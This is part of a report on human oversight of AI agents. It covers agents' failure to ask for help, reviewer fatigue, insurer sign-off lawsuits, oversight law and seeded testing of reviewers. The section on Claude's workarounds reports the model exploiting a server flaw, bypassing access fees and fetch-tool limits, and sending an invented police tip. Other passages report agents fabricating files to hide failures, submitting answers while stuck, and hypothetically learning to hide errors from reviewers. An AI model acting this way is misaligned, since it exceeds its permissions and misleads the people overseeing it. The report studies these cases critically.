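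### Noticing that something is missing

The models in that study had to choose between acting and escalating in every case. A working agent usually isn't prompted to make that choice and has to notice for itself that it needs help. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built HiL-Bench to test whether agents do this.

The study used 300 coding tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. People introduced three to five gaps into each task. Some gaps were missing facts, such as a query about "quick pit stops" that didn't define "quick". Others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. Most became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask questions at any time, and a language model standing in for a knowledgeable colleague answered the questions that addressed a gap.

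The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, had to ask | Software changes, full information | Software changes, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
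| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These pass rates understate the agents' judgment, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database queries. If its chance was the same for each gap, it would resolve all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time. Still, no model resolved more than 37% of the gaps in the software tasks.

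The agents also asked poor questions. Only 26% of Claude's questions on software tasks addressed a real gap. A deployer that paid someone to answer them could rightly consider most of that time wasted, but setting a lower target for questions wouldn't teach the agent which ones are worth asking.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that information was missing and went ahead on false assumptions, while Claude more often recognized the problem. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues' automated grader classed as alignment failures, Claude's reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, yet it submitted an answer anyway. We would expect this if training had rewarded submitting over stopping, but it could also happen if Claude had little practice at asking. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The companies have since released new models,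 which may behave differently.

### Training agents to ask

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions on two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap. The overall score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that never asks scores zero. If agents were ranked by escalation rate, with lower rates counted as better, the agent that never asks would come first.

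Trinh and colleagues then used a related reward to train Qwen3 32B, a model with downloadable weights. The model earned 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Without that final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. The final reward lowers that threshold. A deployer whose experts are expensive could set a larger penalty. A penalty of 0.3, for example, would raise the threshold to 50% before counting the final reward.

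The model learned to ask better questions and completed more of the tasks it hadn't trained on, although the reward didn't depend on completing tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The failure to ask therefore depends at least partly on training. But every task's instructions had at least three gaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would ask needless questions when its instructions were complete.

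*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead has an agent keep updating its estimate of whether it will succeed. The agent hands over to a stronger model, rather than a person, when the expected benefit is large enough. The method performed as predicted in simulations, but it fails if the agent's confidence poorly predicts its success, the same weakness that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found.

### When approvals become training data

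Time pressure on reviewers could affect how an agent behaves as well as which of its errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve work without examining it, and training on those approvals favors agents whose work is easy to approve.

The reward example shows how this could also discourage questions. Suppose an agent earns 1 when a reviewer approves its action, 0 when the reviewer rejects it and 0.6 for asking. The reviewer approves every correct action and catches a share d of the wrong ones. Acting then earns 1 − d × (1 − p) on average, so the agent does better by asking only when

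p < 1 − 0.4 ÷ d

| Reviewer's catch rate (d) | Ask when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 40% or less | Never ask |

If reviewers had the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's testers, an agent that was certain to be wrong would still earn 0.86 for acting, more than it would for asking. Under these assumptions, a deployer that rushed its reviewers would also train its agent to guess rather than ask.

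The loop might limit itself, because reviewers would see more errors from an agent that guessed more, and people are better at finding errors when they are common. This wouldn't help if the agent also learned to make its errors harder to see. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what a reviewer won't inspect could hide problems.

They call the loop "potential", and the evidence they cite supports only parts of it. People preferred and trusted models that validated them more often than other people would have. Users also gave favorable ratings to real conversations with Claude in which their beliefs or actions had drifted from reality. In other studies, agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files. These findings suggest that approval can be a poor guide to quality and that agents can mislead the people who check them. But none of this research examines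 whether training on tired reviewers' approvals changes an agent's behavior.

A developer could test the loop by training one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from the end of long shifts. It could then compare how often each copy asks for help and how often it conceals a mistake. The loop also depends on how much developers rely on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift toward training on feedback from AI models. This shift would weaken tired reviewers' influence on the agent, though Mitchell and colleagues see it as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will correct an agent's faults.

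### Claude's workarounds

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions Anthropic hadn't intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a token or fee that restricted access to data. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Claude sent an invented tip to a police department in one case. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

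*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence. Claude couldn't finish the task as given, and it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. According to the summary, the cases arose in ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms.

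An agent might behave this way if its training had rewarded finishing but not stopping to ask. However, the cases are not evidence that escalation metrics or completion rewards were the cause. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of them if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. That is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that coding agents stayed within their limits once the request spelled them out.

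The cases also can't show how common the behavior is. As Rijo points out, Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents there were or what share of runs they occurred in, so readers can't compare them with the times Claude stopped as it should have. Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July 2026, and it is still searching a larger set. It has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions.

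## When does a quick sign-off count as human review in law?

A law or a contract requires a person to make some decisions, so a deployer can't lawfully bring its escalation rate down to zero. It can still cut the time each decision takes. Two American lawsuits against health insurers concern how little a person can do before the software is really making the decision. In both cases, people signed off on decisions that software had helped to prepare, though neither insurer used an AI agent. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and neither case has reached trial.

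### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the investigative news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal company documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each.

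ProPublica's documents and interviews with former employees describe the process as follows:

1. Cigna drew up a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments. It called the list PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis".
2. Software compared each claim with the list and marked mismatches for denial.
3. The marked claims went in batches to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
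4. The director signed the whole batch electronically without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.
5. The patient received a denial letter with the director's signature and could appeal.

Batch denial made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny claims for inexpensive tests. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim. Many of the tests on the list cost about as much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Patients would bear most of the cost of any mistakes, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal.

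Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. ProPublica does not report that Cigna set a quota.

Cigna called the article "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. It added that its reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. In its answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

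Cigna gives its fullest defense in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which summarizes both sides' positions. Cigna argues that its directors did review the claims. It says they had the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. It also says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

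This defense is reasonable if the only question is whether two codes match, because software can check that reliably and a doctor would add little by rechecking. It is weaker if the answer depends on the patient. ProPublica describes a man whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer who read his medical record overturned the decision seven months after the test. The case shows what a reviewer can miss without the patient's medical record, though one case can't establish how often PxDx was wrong.

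### The ruling of March 2025

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, but Judge Dale Drozd allowed two claims to continue in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The order doesn't establish what Cigna did, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

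The first concerns Cigna's own promise. The plaintiffs say their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that directors did decide, because they used PxDx. Drozd held that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

The second concerns a California statute under which only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The statute doesn't mention review time, but Drozd considered it. If doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". The ruling therefore suggests that a review can be too short to count, but doesn't indicate how long is enough.

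Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the two surviving claims after Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases.

By August 2026, the two sides had mostly finished exchanging documents. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which they filed that month, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by October 29 to represent other patients in a class action, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, and no court has yet heard the evidence.

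### UnitedHealth's 1% target

The UnitedHealth case concerns a target for staff rather than review time. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that manages nursing-home care after a hospital stay. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* collects their articles.

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and predicts when the patient will be ready for discharge. A case manager gathers the medical records, runs the software and either presses for more care or recommends that the insurer stop paying. A physician makes the final decision.

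According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target was for case managers to keep patients' total days within 3% of the software's projection. In 2023, it tightened the target to less than 1%. If the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the case manager would miss the new target if they stayed 101 days or more in total.

Suppose a case manager handles 100 patients, each with a projected stay of 17 days. Ten need five more days, and the rest leave on schedule.

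| | 2022 target (3%) | 2023 target (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected days | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Extra days the target allows | 51 | 17 |
| Extra days the ten patients need | 50 | 50 |
| Five-day extensions that fit within the target | 10 | 3 |

Under the 1% target, the case manager can support only three of the ten extensions, unless other patients leave early. A justified extension counts the same as a wasteful one, so the target penalizes case managers for disagreeing with the software even when they are right.

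The target would do less harm if the software was right on average, because patients who recovered quickly would offset those who needed longer. It would do the most harm to case managers whose patients were sicker than the software assumed. Small caseloads also leave less room for exceptions. One case manager told STAT about having 27 patients. At 17 days each, the target would allow fewer than five extra days among all of them. The case manager also said the list had grown to 40 in one recent week and that it was impossible to handle every case properly.

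UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria and that the tool serves "as a guide" for discussing a patient's needs with families and care providers. A naviHealth spokesman described the predictions as "estimates only" in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The company also said that the 1% target was one of several measures and that it didn't judge employees on it alone.

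Even if the tool only guides the physician, it could still influence the outcome. If case managers stop asking for extensions, the physician sees fewer reasons to grant them. A person would still make the final decision, but the target would have affected the recommendation behind it.

The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of its effect on patients is weaker because STAT interviewed only three former employees. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, which included paperwork deadlines as well as the length-of-stay target.

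### The discovery order of March 2026

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because the company's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the software had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases.

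In its *Order* (2026) of March 9, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on which documents UnitedHealth had to produce:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on the tool's goals and on whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions | The tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
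| Savings it expected on such care when it bought naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |
| Records of its internal AI board's oversight of the tool | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

In its order, the court treated staff incentives as relevant to whether people really made the decisions. A deployer's targets can therefore become evidence against it, even if a physician signed every denial.

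The court also cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. The timing doesn't prove that the software or the target caused the increase. The court left for later the main question of whether the tool made coverage decisions.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

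These rules cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say a reviewer needs, but neither article sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or limits on staff targets. A reviewer could argue that "support" includes enough time, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own resources. Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

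The rules don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Many agents will never be subject to these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems and that agents don't necessarily qualify. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't qualify. The act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for health insurance but doesn't mention private insurers' handling of claims, so even a European version of PxDx might not count as high-risk.

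### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When a company is allowed to make such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

A company could try to avoid these restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. Guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines don't set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, or restrict productivity targets.

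The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored a woman's ability to repay, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

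By analogy, if reviewers nearly always follow an agent's proposals, the deployer might struggle to show that the reviewers make the decisions, unless it has evidence of what they checked.

### The UK's 2025 act

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It also lets companies make more decisions automatically than before, as long as they tell people, let them contest the outcome and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

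The act doesn't define "meaningful" in terms of time, caseload or targets, though ministers can make regulations on what counts. In AI guidance that predates the act, the privacy regulator tells organizations to give reviewers the authority, incentives and support to override the system when necessary. The regulator also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A deployer that rewards only speed would have trouble following this guidance.

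### California's two sets of rules

California has the strictest of these rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, a state law has prohibited software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A director who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would find it hard to comply, regardless of the time spent signing.

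The state's health code also prohibits health plans from paying claims reviewers based on how many claims they deny, but this rule doesn't prevent a plan from setting targets for speed.

California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Companies already using such systems must comply by January 1, 2027.

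| Law | What the reviewer must consider | Authority to override | Staff targets or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's output and limits | Required | Not addressed |
| GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Required by the guidelines | Not addressed |
| UK 2025 act | Not specified in the act | Required by the guidance | Suitable incentives, under the guidance |
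| California health insurance law | The patient's history and circumstances | A licensed professional must decide | No pay based on the number of denials |
| California privacy rules | The output and other relevant information | Required | Not addressed |

None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. A fixed minimum would be easy to check but hard to set, because cases differ in difficulty. People can also spend longer on a decision without becoming more critical. Requiring reviewers to consider particular information avoids the need for a fixed minimum, because the deployer then has to allow enough time to read it.

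Under the GDPR, the UK act and California's privacy rules, a deployer avoids some or all of the duties that come with automated decisions if its human reviewer counts as genuine. These laws therefore also give the deployer a reason to employ the cheapest reviewer that a regulator will accept.

### Do oversight requirements legitimize bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that this problem goes deeper than poor drafting. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and made the following argument:

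1. Governments permit the use of risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. Research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem safe without correcting them.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line reviewer instead of the officials and vendors who chose the system.

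Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it before the agency adopts it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

The insurance cases fit parts of this argument. Cigna and UnitedHealth both defend their systems by pointing to the doctors who make the final decision. If the allegations are true, those doctors gave the companies legal cover but did little to check the systems' output. Green wrote about governments, though, and a private insurer has no equivalent duty to seek public approval.

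The second step of the argument is also weaker as a general claim, because people oversee some systems well when they review selected cases with good information and enough time, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Green's demand for evidence allows for this, since a deployer with good reviewers could provide it.

One reason to keep oversight requirements, even where reviewers perform badly, is that they give people grounds to sue. The patients in the Cigna case failed to state a claim that their plans owed them benefits, but they could continue because the plan and a state law required a doctor to decide. If neither had required a person to decide, Cigna could have automated the denials openly.

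Requiring human review can also protect people by making denials more expensive. When a denial required a nurse's and a doctor's attention, Cigna paid many small claims without a dispute. Drozd similarly wrote that requiring a professional's review makes insurers more likely to pay claims. However, some of the claims Cigna paid were probably for unnecessary tests, and everyone who pays premiums shares that cost.

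Appeals are a poor substitute for a proper first review if few people use them. STAT reports that most denials of nursing-home care are eventually overturned, but patients may have to pay for their care or go without it in the meantime. If only 5% of patients appeal, as Cigna expected, and those with good claims are no more likely to appeal than others, even a perfect appeals process would leave 95% of wrongful denials in place.

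Green's proposal and the existing requirements are compatible. A law could keep the reviewer and also require the deployer to show that the reviewer catches errors, though none of the laws compared here explicitly does both.

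## How can review be measured without weakening it?

A deployer can compare the benefit of review with its cost by testing its reviewers and rechecking some of the cases that the agent settled alone.

### Seeded test cases

The most direct way to measure review is to plant known errors in the reviewers' queue. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the companies' own reviewers. Anthropic's experiment used a similar method, but on testers recruited for a study.

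The refund shop could run such tests as follows:

1. An employee outside the review team takes correct proposals and changes one fact in each, such as the purchase date or the account that receives the money. Most of the errors should resemble the agent's real ones, with a few rare and expensive ones added.
2. A second person confirms that a reviewer could find each error from the information on the screen.
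3. The software adds the cases to the ordinary queue at unpredictable times and blocks the payments, so a wrong approval does no damage.
4. A reviewer gets credit only for rejecting a proposal for the right reason. Otherwise, someone who rejected everything would score 100%.
5. The software then tells the reviewer that the case was a test and what the error was.

For years, airports have used a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system tells them at once whether it was projected. The tests may also improve detection, because they make threats less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

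*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.2 million fake threats projected into X-ray images of bags at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores reflect real ability. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. A deployer can therefore use seeded tests to compare reviewers' performance from month to month, but should expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

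One reason for the gap is that some projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. But the effect on scores may be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that removing badly aligned threats would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

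Screeners can also learn to recognize the images. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. According to *Aviation Security*, a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also replaces images that are too easy and reassesses those that screeners often miss.

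Managers can spoil the tests too. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) describes a 2006 email titled "TEST WARNING" that contained notices between airport directors about tests of their security procedures. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the coordinator of some local tests stood at the checkpoint, which may have alerted the screeners. Tests by TSA's separate inspection office produced better information. Managers should therefore not run the tests that their own staff take.

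### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 80%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n cases is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the true catch rate for errors like these could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | Margin of error |
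|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | ±25 points |
| 50 | 40 | 80% | ±11 points |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| 800 | 640 | 80% | ±2.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tests. Detecting a change is harder because both months' results are uncertain. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 the next month, the measured rate has fallen by 10 points, but the margin on that difference is 17 points. The shop would need about 290 tests in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70%. With 50 tests a month, it can detect a large drop in the catch rate but would have to combine several months to see a slow decline.

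Scores for individual reviewers are even less certain. If five reviewers share the 50 tests, each gets ten, and a score of eight out of ten has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Buser and colleagues calculated how many tests it takes to tell screeners apart, using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. On average, a screener needed 125 tests in six months to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The numbers will differ for refunds, but ten tests a month are clearly too few to justify disciplining anyone.

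### What other measures add

Seeded tests can't detect errors in the 800 refunds a week that the agent settles alone. To find those, the shop can take a random sample and have a second person decide each case from the order history, without seeing the agent's answer. Suppose this person checks 200 of the 3,200 refunds that the agent settles in four weeks and finds four errors. The estimated error rate is 2%, or 64 errors in total, though the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 160.

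Review time is more informative when the shop compares it with the difficulty of the case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for two signs of failing attention: review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers spend no longer on complex cases than on simple ones. Faster reviews can have a harmless explanation, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster. It also made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Without measuring accuracy, the studies could not have shown that people saved time without making more mistakes, or that their extra confidence was unjustified.

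The override rate can mislead on its own, as the earlier examples showed, but the shop can combine it with the catch rate to estimate the number of errors that reached reviewers:

errors put before reviewers = correct overrides ÷ catch rate

If reviewers correctly reject 64 proposals and their catch rate is 80%, they probably reviewed about 80 faulty proposals and missed 16 of them. If correct rejections fall but the estimated total stays at 80, the reviewers have become worse and the agent has not improved.

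Finally, the shop can include later harm in its cost per case. It would group refunds by the month of the decision and keep adding the cost of disputes, repeat calls and wrong payments for, say, 90 days. If a cut in review merely moved costs to the finance department, those costs would then appear in the same figure as the saving.

| Measure | What it can detect | Monthly cost to the shop | How someone could game it |
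|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded test cases | Errors that reviewers miss | 2.5 hours for 50 tests, plus time to create them | Warn reviewers or plant easy errors |
| Random re-review | Errors that never reached a reviewer | 10 hours for 200 cases | Leave difficult cases out of the sample |
| Review time by difficulty | Skimming | Very little, as software logs the time | Leave a finished case open on the screen |
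| Override rate with catch rate | Whether the agent or the reviewers have changed | About 4 hours to recheck 80 overrides | Reject proposals over trivial details |
| Cost per case with later harm | Savings that cause losses elsewhere | Shared records between departments | Stop counting early or ignore customers' losses |

Incomplete records are a simpler problem. GAO found that airports had not sent all their threat-projection results to TSA's national database, which limited TSA's ability to use them to improve training.

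### Designing the work around the reviewer

Better measurement won't help much if the job is impossible to do well, so the first design choice is which actions need a person. The break-even rule favors reserving review for large or irreversible actions. The shop could have a person review every refund above a set amount and every payment to a new account, and let small refunds go ahead with some re-reviewed at random. It could also hold payments for a day, so that a mistake found the same afternoon can be fixed before any money is lost.

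Grouping related actions can further reduce the number of decisions. If the agent wants to cancel a subscription, refund three charges and close the account, the reviewer can judge all five changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show everything it would change. Cigna's alleged batches, by contrast, combined unrelated patients' claims. A reviewer may still miss one bad action among four good ones, and the shop can test for this by planting a single error in an otherwise correct group.

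A caseload limit protects reviewers' attention. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center on security screening, cites a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed tasks about every 20 minutes. Reviewing refunds is slower and more varied than screening X-ray images, so the shop shouldn't copy these times. It could compare the seeded catch rate early and late in a shift, and set the limit below the caseload at which the rate starts to fall.

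Reviewers also need spare capacity for emergencies. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the agent. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the whole delay, from the agent's action to the fix. They also calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's reported rate of about 50 human reviews a week. Anthropic could presumably review faster in a crisis, but a team that is fully occupied on a normal day has little room to do so.

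Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating oversight from any role that benefits from the agent's output. In the shop, reviewers could report to the finance department, while the customer-service manager stays responsible for speed. A small company may not have enough staff for this, but it can at least have someone else choose the test cases.

Someone must then act on the results. By June 2019, TSA had not closed any of the nine security weaknesses that its inspection office had submitted to a new process for fixing them. GAO attributed this partly to a lack of deadlines. Measuring a fall in the catch rate is similarly useless unless a named manager has to respond by a set date.

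### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Many of these ideas appear in an inventory of remedies that Mitchell and colleagues compiled from research on automation, psychology and interface design. They did not test the remedies. The table sorts the inventory by the research they cite and the experiments described earlier.

| Group | Tested, and where | Proposals and untested practices |
|---|---|---|
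| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first, or delaying the AI's answer (decisions with AI advice); questions that prompt reflection (AI-assisted search and writing); approval before risky actions (coding agents, with poor results) | – |
| Decision design | Interfaces that direct attention (agents and court cases, with mixed results); stated limits on what the agent may do (coding agents and their classifiers, not human reviewers) | Reviewing related actions together; automated checks before human review |
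| Behavioral monitoring | Seeded errors (baggage screening); changes in acceptance rates (medical alerts) | Tracking review time for signs of fatigue; regular audits; AI systems that watch for tired reviewers; **new:** tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise; **new:** tracking whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire |
| Training and exercises | General training (did not prevent automation bias) | Regular practice without AI; training people to notice their own fatigue |
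| Workload and scheduling | Breaks (laboratory attention tasks) | Rotation between tasks; shared shifts, as in airline rules |
| Role design | – | Matching reviewers' expertise to the work; separating roles; rewarding careful review |

Mitchell and colleagues introduced the two items marked as new. Grouped review and automated checks also have little support, since both rely partly or wholly on an anonymous website about coding practices. "Untested" means that nobody has shown the remedy improves oversight of agents, even if it is standard practice elsewhere, as shift limits are at airlines.

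Even the remedies that have been tested mostly come from other kinds of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on AI oversight as largely either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. A deployer that adopts one of these remedies should therefore measure the catch rate before and after.

A new proposal would track reviewers' requests for evidence. A reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing, but one who keeps asking can still miss errors. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw evidence of a defect and misinterpreted it, so counting their checks would have made them look careful.

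Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, separate roles, seeded errors and audits have the advantage of working even when a reviewer's judgment declines. Training people to notice their own fatigue, by contrast, depends on the judgment that fatigue impairs.

They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A deployer could collect data to support its reviewers and later use it to rate or dismiss them. Some airports already reward or penalize screeners for their threat-projection scores. This gives screeners a reason to game the scores by hunting for artificial-looking images, and they may then pay less attention to real threats.

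Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these risks against the benefits. One reasonable approach is to base staffing decisions on the review team's combined results and show individual results only to the reviewer and a trainer. A missed test could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, instead of a lower wage. A team also accumulates enough tests for a useful estimate much sooner than one person does.

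### Two dashboards, one month

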